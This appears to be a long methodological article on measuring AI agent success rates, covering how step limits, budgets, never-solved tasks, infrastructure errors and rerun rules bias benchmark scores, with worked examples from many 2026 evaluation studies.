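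A run that ends with a wrong submission differs from one that exhausts its step limit because the agent has finished, and a larger budget would not change the answer. The same is true when the agent gives up, unless the framework prompts it to continue. Statisticians call wrong submissions and giving up competing events because they end the run and so prevent the event of interest, success.

Confusing the two leads to wrong estimates. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for survival data, drops each case when it is censored and assumes it would have gone on to do as well as the cases still under observation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to study when agents first choose to end an episode, and treats episodes that reach 20 steps as censored. That is reasonable because an agent that has not ended the episode by step 20 could still do so later.

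If the engineer used the same method for success and treated all 24 unsuccessful endings as censored, the estimated success rate at 40 steps would be about 67%. But only 62 of the 100 runs had succeeded by then, and all the others had either ended or reached step 40. The estimate is too high because the method treats an agent that submitted a wrong answer at step 15 as if it could still succeed at step 30. There is a case for censoring the six infrastructure errors, but not the ten wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling correct and incorrect completion as competing events and censoring only unfinished responses.

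Dropping the exhausted runs is also a mistake if the aim is to estimate success with unlimited steps. Without the 14 runs, the success rate is 62/86, or 72.1%. For this to equal the success rate on all 100 runs, the exhausted runs would have to succeed at the same rate as the others:

(62 + 14r) / 100 = 62/86, so r = 62/86 = 72.1%

About ten of the 14 runs would have to succeed if they continued past the step limit. That is hard to believe, because 11 of the 14 came from the four tasks that the agent failed every time. If two of the 14 succeeded with a higher limit, the success rate would be 64%.

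Exhausted runs can also generally be expected to be harder than the rest. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares the tokens agents need with the time people need for the same tasks. The fewest tokens an agent needs to succeed at a task rise roughly in proportion to the human time, though with considerable variation. A fixed limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and dropping the exhausted runs leaves a set of shorter and probably easier tasks.

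An engineer who wants to know what happens beyond the limit has to let some runs continue, but a random sample can be enough. Lotan and colleagues observe only a random share of tasks for long enough to check their predictions, and weight each observed error by one divided by the chance of observing that task. They note that counting every stopped run as a prediction error makes the predictions too cautious, while ignoring the hidden errors makes them too optimistic. In the example, the engineer could continue seven of the 14 runs, chosen at random, and count each success twice. Continuing only the runs that looked promising would overestimate the benefit of a higher limit.

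### A small increase in budget

Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether failed runs would succeed with larger budgets. They ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges in one framework, D-CIPHER, with up to four prompting strategies per model and one attempt for each combination of model, strategy and challenge. Of the 852 failed runs, 50% ended because they exhausted their monetary budget, 25% because the agent gave up and 19% because they reached a limit on planning rounds. The rest ended because of tool errors, timeouts or terminated processes.

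These shares varied by model. GPT-5.3 Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its whole budget in 95%. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar contrast on Cybench, another set of security challenges, where one model reached its token limit in 19% of failed runs and another in about 81%. Excluding runs that reach their limits would therefore favour some models over others, just as excluding timeouts favours slow agents.

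The researchers then changed one setting at a time and measured how many of the relevant failed tasks the agent then solved. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and sample sizes, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Change | Model | Failures tested | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget from $3 to $5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 4 (14%) | 6–32% |
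| Budget from $3 to $5 | GPT-5 | 29 | 3 (10%) | 4–26% |
| Planning rounds from 30 to 50 | GPT-5 | 9 | 1 (11%) | 2–44% |
| Prompt to persist | GPT-5.3 Codex | 47 | 7 (15%) | 7–28% |
| Prompt to persist and not give up | GPT-5.3 Codex | 41 | 4 (10%) | 4–23% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect limited competence rather than limited resources, noting that the remaining runs either used up the larger allowance too or hit a different limit. They also found that on the harder challenges, 76% of successful runs recognised the program's main algorithm, compared with 46% of failed ones. This suggests that in many failed runs, the agent had not understood the program, and spending a few more dollars might not have changed that.

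The rescue rates are limited evidence for this conclusion. Both limits rose by only two-thirds, and a run that exhausts $5 might still have succeeded with more, just as one that exhausts $3 might have. The samples are also small, so the true rescue rate for Opus could be as high as nearly a third. Finally, all the runs used the same framework, and a different one might have used the money better.

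On the other hand, the benefit of the extra $2 could be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers did not repeat the failed challenges at the original budget, so some of the successes at the higher budget may be due to luck.

Dropping the exhausted runs would be misleading. The published rates imply that Opus solved 53 of 85 challenges (62%) with the default prompt, and that 28 of its 32 failures exhausted their budget. Excluding those 28 would raise the success rate to 93% (53 of 57), while counting the four that succeeded with the larger budget would raise it to about 67%.

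### Much larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes security tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Success rates rose, especially for newer models, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens could have concluded that the models were unable to do those tasks.

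AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for longer simulated attacks, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether this extends beyond security. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual, condensed the context when it grew too long and let the models submit repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the highest level that published evaluations typically use to the level in the study. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

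| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
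| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the increase in budget was small, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The study includes only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so the average for that benchmark is uncertain.

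The starting point also explains an apparent contradiction with AISI's blog post, which reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Published evaluations of TerminalBench use from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. An evaluator at the low end would miss much more of this gain than one at the high end.

In the *Reveree* results, Opus solved four more of the 85 challenges, a gain of 4.7 points, after about three-quarters of a doubling in budget. By the same calculation, that is roughly 6 points per doubling, more than on any benchmark in the table. The estimate depends on four rescues, some of which may be luck, and it doesn't show whether the gains would continue. But a 14% rescue rate after such a small increase is compatible with large gains from a much bigger budget, so it cannot establish a limit of competence.

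Some of the gain that McFadyen and colleagues report comes from extra attempts at the answer. They count a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct, and in half of the runs the model learned whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Counting only the first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use, lowered the solve rates on most benchmarks. Larger budgets probably help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether a flag is valid.

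McFadyen and colleagues warn that a success curve can plateau because of a cap on turns or a timeout, even when plenty of tokens remain. A plateau therefore does not prove a capability limit either. To check whether a limit is still restricting an agent, they compare success at the full budget with success at half of it, and scale the difference to a tenfold increase in budget. They treat a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase as weak remaining growth. In the invented example, the success rate rose by 12 points between 20 and 40 steps, so the engineer cannot conclude that 62% is the agent's maximum.

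Evaluators still have good reasons to use a common limit. AISI limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed too often for the tests to measure how long a task they can handle. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Estimates of progress also change with the limit. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably complete security tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million, it could reliably complete tasks that take about 4 hours.

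Cost is another reason to stop a run. AISI and Irregular calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Raising the step limit lowers this figure at first, as more runs succeed, then raises it when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. A developer can reasonably set the limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest, as long as the published success rate counts runs that reach the limit as failures at that budget.

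### When extra time does not help

More time can also help agents finish more work without making that work better. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. They varied the information in the prompt, the model's size and reasoning settings, the instructions to check its work, and the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes). They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks.

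The share of runs that submitted an answer in time ranged from 61.7% for RNA folding to 95.3% for a set of astronomy questions. Across the four tasks, 42% of the configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others, and for RNA folding 72% did. A developer who ran each configuration once would often misjudge whether it could finish.

Wiedmann and colleagues score only completed runs, but they also report completion rates. Their main measure is what fraction of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model the agent closes. The averages are nearly equal, at 0.85 for RNA folding and 0.84 for classifying DNA sequences, but the agents completed only 61.7% of the RNA runs, compared with 89.3% of the DNA runs. If every unfinished run counts as closing none of the gap, the averages fall to 0.53 and 0.75.

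With the small and medium models, a longer time limit raised the completion rate but lowered the average score of the completed runs. With the largest model, both improved. Extra time raised the scores of agents that had instructions for using the specialist model, but not of those with less information. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without enough information or ability may use the extra time to continue an unproductive approach until it has something to submit.

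The falling averages could partly be a selection effect, since a longer limit lets slower and perhaps weaker runs finish and receive scores. The researchers checked this by comparing only configurations that completed under every time limit, and the pattern largely remained. A lower average among completed runs doesn't necessarily mean the extra time did harm, because more runs produced a result.

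The effect of the time limit also depends on the model. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit affected its scores more than any other setting did, including the information in the prompt.

A larger budget is even less likely to help when agents stop before using the one they have. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. Each run allowed 150 actions. Of the 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared the case finished, and 219 (21%) reached the limit.

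These counts give an upper bound on how much allowing more actions could raise the success rate. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, or 46.7%. If every run that reached the limit had succeeded with more actions, the rate would have been 57.8%. This bound assumes that agents in the other runs would still have stopped when they did. But they could see how many actions remained, so a higher limit might have changed their plans.

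Models again vary widely around the average. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while the model Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini a verified list of steps for each case without raising the limit, the share of its runs that reached every outcome and broke no rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. Gemini therefore had enough actions to finish most cases, but it had trouble working out what to do.

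*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested the effect of the limit. It gave agents 5 million tokens to build an efficient, reusable solution to a large workload, and they ended 39 of the 60 runs voluntarily. When the researchers let agents continue past the limit, some improved substantially, but most still fell short for other reasons. One agent concluded that its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions, so it delivered 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

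## Tasks the model never completes

In the invented example, the biggest increase in the success rate, from 62% to 77.5%, came from dropping four tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs. A bottleneck task is one that a given model has completed in none of its runs, so the developer attributes the failures to the model. Five failed runs don't establish this, because an agent can easily fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

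### What a row of failures rules out

Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is p and its runs are independent. The chance of k failures in a row is then (1 − p)^k. A high p makes a long row of failures unlikely, so the failures count as evidence against high values of p. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of k failures falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

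This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The lower bound is zero, since a true success rate of zero is consistent with any number of failures.

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |

Each of the engineer's four tasks could therefore have a true success rate of up to 45%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 failed runs per task. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training language models to admit when they don't know an answer, derives the same formula and warns that a group of failures does not imply a rate of zero. Even after 8,192 failed attempts at a question, the true rate could be up to about 0.037%, according to *The Invisible Leash* (2025).

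A model that fails a task in one run may still be able to complete it. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. A developer who saw only one run would have thought that two problems the model solved in the other were beyond its ability. The two runs used different frameworks, which may explain some of the difference.

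The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the runs are independent. A model that generates text with little randomness may make the same mistake every time, in which case the engineer learns hardly more from five runs than from one. The second is that the tester chose the task before seeing the results. If 20 tasks all have a true success rate of 30%, an agent will, on average, fail all five runs on three or four of them by chance (0.7⁵ is 16.8%), and a developer who then looks for bottleneck tasks will mistake these for bottlenecks.

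However, luck alone is a poor explanation for the failures on the engineer's four tasks. If the agent had its average success rate of 62% on all 20 tasks, the chance of it failing a given task all five times would be 0.8%. The four tasks are almost certainly harder than the others, but not necessarily impossible.

More runs can show how close to zero the success rate on such tasks is. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a coding agent based on the small model Gemma 4 E4B eight times on each of 128 tasks. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time and 83 never. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs between them on each of the 83 unsolved tasks. They succeeded in 10 of these 664 runs, on seven tasks.

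Eight failures on one of the 83 tasks are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% on that task. The average success rate across all 83 in the new runs was 1.5%, so "never solved" was a good prediction for most of them. Nguyen doesn't credit the modifications with the 10 successes, because an agent with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all of its first eight runs 43% of the time.

### Dropping tasks because of their results

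Removing tasks with no successes raises the success rate even when no task is harder than any other. Suppose again that every task has a true rate p and that the developer runs each one k times. All the successes belong to tasks that stay in, but only a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of the tasks do. The expected rate on the remaining tasks is

p / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

With a true rate of 30%, this gives the following results.

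| Runs per task | Tasks dropped | Expected rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 34% | 46% |
| 5 | 17% | 36% |
| 10 | 3% | 31% |

The agent would still have a 30% chance of completing any of these tasks in a new run, including the dropped ones. Dropping tasks therefore makes the agent appear better than it is, and the effect is larger when the developer makes fewer runs.

The same rule can also change how real models rank. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 requests that build on one another. Each model attempted every project four times, and a run succeeded only if it passed every step. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and excludes the projects that each model never completed.

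| Model | Success rate | Projects completed at least once | Rate on those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 17 | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 19 | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 15 | 47% |

Fable overtakes Opus by 14 points because it completed fewer different projects, so it has a smaller denominator. Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol tie on the full set, but the exclusions put Gemini 10 points behind even though it completed four more projects. The rule penalises a model for occasionally solving a hard project. If Opus had completed one more project in one of its four attempts, its conditional rate would have fallen from 58.0% to 56.5%.

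A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the exclusions before testing or by using separate runs to choose them. In the example with identical tasks, the developer could run each task five times, drop those with no successes and run the rest again. The expected rate in the new runs is 30%, because luck in the first runs does not affect the new ones. Only the new runs should count towards the published rate.

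Three times, Nguyen tested several variants of an agent on 48 tasks and picked the one with the most successes. The winners led the original agent by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. Nguyen then set a rule for what would count as an improvement and tested each winner on tasks not used to choose it. The leads changed to −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none of the winners met the rule.

Nguyen's data also allow a rough estimate of how much luck inflates the rate when tasks differ sharply. The original agent succeeded in 55.6% of its runs on the 45 tasks it solved at least once. The two modified versions succeeded in 58.1% of their runs on the same tasks, so the rate did not fall in new runs. One of them may be slightly better than the original, which would hide a small bias. Luck seems to have inflated the rate little, because each task had eight runs and most tasks were either solvable or nearly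 hopeless.

Yet the original agent succeeded in only 19.5% of its runs across all 128 tasks. Separate runs remove the effect of luck, but the remaining tasks are still much easier than the full set.

### An easier mix of tasks

Suppose two customers want to use the agent from the invented example. A fifth of customer A's tasks resemble the four hard ones, as in the original test, and half of customer B's do. Each customer's expected success rate is the average of the agent's success rates on ordinary and hard tasks, weighted by how common each kind is among that customer's tasks.

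| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard tasks | 20% | 50% |
| Rate without hard tasks | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Expected rate if hard tasks never succeed | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| Expected rate if hard tasks succeed 10% of the time | 64.0% | 43.8% |

The developer's figure of 77.5% is too high for both customers and about twice the expected rate for customer B. How many hard tasks a customer has matters much more here than whether the true success rate on those tasks is zero or 10%.

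The mix of tasks can also change by accident. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used free accounts for three models in an early test for *Beyond pass@1*, their study of long tasks. The daily quotas ran out after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated the success rate by up to 15%. They replaced these models with paid ones for the main study, where the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 50.5% on tasks that take between 30 minutes and two hours.

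Models sometimes leave questions unanswered when they are allowed to. In one *REIN* comparison, researchers told Mistral-7B, a small model, that it could answer "I don't know" to questions from a mathematics test. It attempted 58.4% of the questions and got 15.8% of those right, compared with 12.8% when it had to answer every question. But its correct answers made up only 9.2% of the full test, so it was less useful overall even though it seemed more accurate.

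### Model, framework, budget and date

One model's bottleneck tasks are a poor guide to what another model can do. Among the five *OptionWorld* models that shared a framework, Zhang and colleagues found 425 cases in which a model failed the same task in all three runs. In 305 of these (72%), another model completed the task at least once. All five models failed in every run on only 24 of the 192 tasks.

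Strong models differ in the same way. *CWE-bench* (2026) gives agents four attempts at each of 250 software security tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed 68 tasks every time, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 of them at least once. Opus failed 52 tasks every time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 of those at least once. Some of these differences are probably luck, since four failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%.

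Changing the framework or budget can have the same effect as changing the model, as it did for MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI and for agents given larger token budgets in AISI's security tests. A developer who calls a task a bottleneck should therefore name the model, framework and budget.

The date matters because developers update models, sometimes without changing the name, and the websites and other services that agents use also change. An update can remove a bottleneck or create one. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash struggled with a later stage of a task that its predecessor had handled reliably.

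### Unsolved tasks over time

Many models failed AISI's simulated corporate network attack, "The Last Ones", before one completed it. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI tested models released between August 2024 and February 2026, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, and the best run reached step 22. AISI then reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

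A second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, also went uncompleted until a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but with so few runs the improvement could be chance. Chance could also have hidden Mythos's ability to complete these tasks. If its true success rate was 30%, three attempts would all have failed about a third of the time.

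FrontierMath shows a more gradual change. Before Epoch AI's tests of GPT-5 Pro, models had solved eight of the 48 hardest problems at least once. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the number was 20. One of those was a problem that no model had solved before, which GPT-5.4 solved in one of ten additional runs. A count of problems "ever solved" can only rise as testers make more runs, so part of the increase might have happened without better models. (Both counts come from the first version of the test, before Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems and removed 7.)

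Other tasks have remained unsolved through several generations of models. In the SWE-bench Verified data that Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed, all 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks. The agents' models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5. Even with one attempt per agent, 19 failures by such varied agents are much better evidence that a task is difficult than five failures by one agent.

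Twelve of the 55 tasks seem easy. Each needs changes to at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour. One is a bug in the plotting library matplotlib that takes three lines to fix. Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-resolution screens. When a user saves the figure and loads it again, the library treats the doubled value as the original and doubles it again.

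For each of the twelve tasks, the best agent found the right file, and in ten it edited that file, but the repair was always wrong. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the models did not understand how distant parts of the software fit together.

The tests may also have contributed. The twelve repairs had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass, compared with 1.2 for equally small repairs that every agent got right. Some long-unsolved tasks are faulty. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) concluded that 14 of the 40 unsolved tasks it inspected were faulty, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that no task remained unsolved after it repaired 28 of them. The agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data are older than today's best models, which may since have solved some of the 55 tasks.

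### One impossible step or many fairly reliable steps

An agent can fail every run of a task because it cannot do one of the steps, or because the task has so many steps that at least one usually fails. For example, two tasks might each have 50 steps that must all succeed. In the first, the agent always completes 49 steps and never completes the other one. In the second, it completes each step 95% of the time, independently of the rest, so its success rate is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%.

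| | One impossible step | 50 steps at 95% each |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0% | 7.7% |
| Chance of failing all five runs | 100% | 67% |
| Success rate if the possible steps reach 99% | At most 0% | 60.5% |
| Success rate with one retry for each failed step | 0% | 88% |

After five runs, the two tasks will usually both show no successes. But the model can do every step of the second task, which usually fails only because small error rates compound across the steps. A framework that detects failed steps and retries them could raise the task's success rate from 7.7% to 88%, assuming that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If the developer excludes the task as too hard for the model, the success rate will leave out failures that better software could have prevented.

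A modest gain in reliability can also make a long task look newly possible. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were independent and equally hard, an agent that completed each step 90% of the time would finish 3.4% of its runs. At 96.3% per step, it would finish 30%, the rate Mythos Preview achieved. Mythos may have gained an ability that earlier models lacked, but its success alone doesn't show that.

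The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps in Multi-step SWE. The median project has eight steps, so if steps were independent, it would complete about 1% of its runs, but it completed 18.5%. Successes and failures cluster. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

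Zeng and colleagues let agents continue from their own code, so an early mistake can make later steps harder. Some projects may also be hard throughout, which would produce the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues propose separating these explanations by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones. Without such a test, it isn't clear how many of the 38 projects that no model completed contain a step that no model can complete.

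Khanal and colleagues' results depart from independence in the other direction. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, the model would succeed on about 33% of long tasks (0.758⁴), but it succeeded on only 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. This probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs would leave more runs without any. Long tasks probably have harder steps, or more than four times as many steps as short ones.

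Checkpoints can help an engineer distinguish the two kinds of task. Runs that all stop at the same step suggest a single obstacle, while runs that stop at different steps suggest accumulated errors. To test a suspected obstacle, the engineer can restore the state just before it and run that step many times. The upper bound then applies to that step alone, and 64 attempts at one step take far less compute than 64 attempts at the whole task.

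Knowing only which tasks an agent solved may not show which tasks are harder. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models each attempted 50 mazes once, and 45 mazes went unsolved. That count alone is weak evidence that those 45 were harder than the other five. The models succeeded in 8%, 2% and 2% of their runs, so if all 50 mazes were equally hard, we would still expect about 44 to go unsolved.

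None of the solved mazes contained a gate that the agent had to open with a switch, and none needed more than 45 moves. The models may have been unable to handle switches, or may have made too many errors on longer routes. In 139 of the 150 runs, a monitor stopped the agent because it was no longer making progress. This suggests that the agent was stuck but does not show why.

A task can also present several obstacles. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, found an average of 3.5 kinds of failure in the 19 tasks that all five models failed, compared with 2.6 in tasks that only some models failed. The difference may be partly an artefact of counting, because if each model attempted each task once, the first group had five failed runs per task in which to find problems, while the second had fewer than three. Still, each of the 19 tasks involved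 at least two kinds of failure, so fixing one would not necessarily have led to success.

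## Infrastructure errors and faulty tasks

The best reason to exclude a failed run is that it didn't measure the agent's ability. If the model's provider goes offline before the agent takes its first step, the failure reflects only the outage. If a grader rejects every correct answer, the agent fails even when it solves the task. Counting such failures makes the success rate depend partly on infrastructure and benchmark errors.

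Leaving out runs that hit an infrastructure fault is harmless if the fault is unrelated to what the agent did or whether it would have succeeded. A brief outage at a random moment nearly meets this condition, but many faults don't, and they can affect many runs. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed failures on Terminal-Bench, they kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. This removed about 27% of the runs, for reasons such as crashed containers, login errors and interruptions at the provider. With that many runs missing, the results depend heavily on whether the missing runs resembled the rest.

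### Memory limits

A container has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic originally set both to the figure that Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. Up to 6% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard, which uses a more lenient provider.

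In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit. The model, framework and tasks stayed the same.

| Change in resource limits | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 times the recommended resources | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
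| From 3 times to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up by almost 4 points |
| From 1 times to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic concludes that moderate resource headroom mainly removes spurious errors, while additional headroom helps agents solve more tasks. The second claim is well supported. Above three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the rise in the success rate. The rest probably came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

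Anthropic also reports that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. If so, dropping them would inflate the success rate. Anthropic's claim depends on what it saw in the individual runs, because the totals alone don't settle the question. Tripling the resources prevented crashes in 3.7% of runs, and Anthropic's other figures imply that the success rate rose by roughly 2 points, which is what would happen if about half of those runs had then succeeded.

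The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each.

### Why a killed container can be the agent's doing

In one Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing the usual Python libraries for data analysis. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

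The log of the first approach shows an infrastructure error, but the agent's choice helped cause it. Excluding such errors raises the scores of agents that make this choice. Suppose two agents each attempt the task ten times. One writes its own code, finishes every run and gets six right. The other installs the libraries in five runs, all of which the system kills, and gets four of the remaining five right. If the tester excludes the killed runs, the second agent scores 80% and the first 60%, although the second solved the task less often.

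A tester can find out whether the memory limit mattered by repeating the killed runs with more memory. If the repeated runs succeed, the agent can do the task with the extra memory, but the original failures still count in the success rate under the lower limit.

Some faults affect only one framework. Claude Code crashed because the Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers lacked procps, a small system package. Buchanan and colleagues report that the AI company Z.ai raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% by fixing this and other problems with the environment. A tester who saw only the crashes could have blamed the framework, the container or the model.

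### How Terminal-Bench sets its limits

In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the May 2026 revision, the maintainers raised resource limits that were too tight. The new limits give a known correct solution and the grader at least 1.5 times the resources they need. This guarantees that the task is feasible, but an agent may need more resources than the known solution because it has to explore and test before it knows the answer.

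Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates to August 2026, uses Anthropic's method instead. The maintainers first ran the tasks with plenty of spare processing power and memory, then chose limits on both that did not affect the final results. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

Time limits can matter as much as memory. Buchanan and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex with Terminus-2, a simple framework built for Terminal-Bench. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Much of Codex's advantage under the standard limits therefore came from its speed.

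When limits are generous, few runs hit them, so it matters much less whether those runs are excluded. The remaining errors in version 4.0 are mostly refusals by the model and responses that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded that length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and the maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows longer responses. These errors depend on both the model's behaviour and the tester's configuration, so there is little reason to treat them as random faults.

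Changing the set of tasks also changes the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0, including two that every current model solved five times out of five. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on version 3.0, 34.4%. If it solved both of those tasks every time, removing them alone would lower its score to 32.6%. Version 4.0 removed two of the other tasks because models refused to do them, which would tend to raise scores.

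Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which old results remain valid. A change to the tasks or the agent's resources raises the first number and requires new runs. A change to the grader raises the second, and testers can regrade existing runs. A change that doesn't affect results, such as an edit to the documentation, raises the third.

### Rerunning failed runs

A tester may repeat a faulty run instead of dropping it, but repeating only the failures can bias the result. The table shows the effect for tasks on which an agent's true success rate is 50%.

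| Rule | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Run each task once | 50% |
| Repeat each failure and keep the new result | 75% |
| Repeat each failure and average the two results for that task | 62.5% |
| Repeat every run affected by a random fault, whatever its result | 50% |

The second rule gives the agent another attempt at tasks it failed, but not at tasks it passed. Averaging the results still leaves a bias, because a task passed on the first try keeps its full score. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, a guide to submitting results to Terminal-Bench, allows developers to combine batches of runs and lists rerunning failed tasks as one reason to do so. This is sensible if "failed" means that the machines crashed, but if it includes wrong answers, the combined score could be too high.

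To avoid the bias, the tester has to decide which faults justify a rerun without looking at the grades, repeat every run that had such a fault, and use the new result even if the old one was a pass. The last step matters because disrupted runs can pass, as 11.8% of graded timeouts did on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three models in three frameworks on 642 software tasks. If a run reached its time limit or an infrastructure fault ended it, the study repeated it once, but only if it had not passed. This one-sided rule applied to every combination of model and framework, but combinations that ran out of time more often received more second chances.

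In their main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those passed anyway. Rerunning only the 13 that failed could raise its score by up to 2 points but could not lower it. In the framework comparison, the best and worst frameworks were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, so a few successful reruns could change the ranking.

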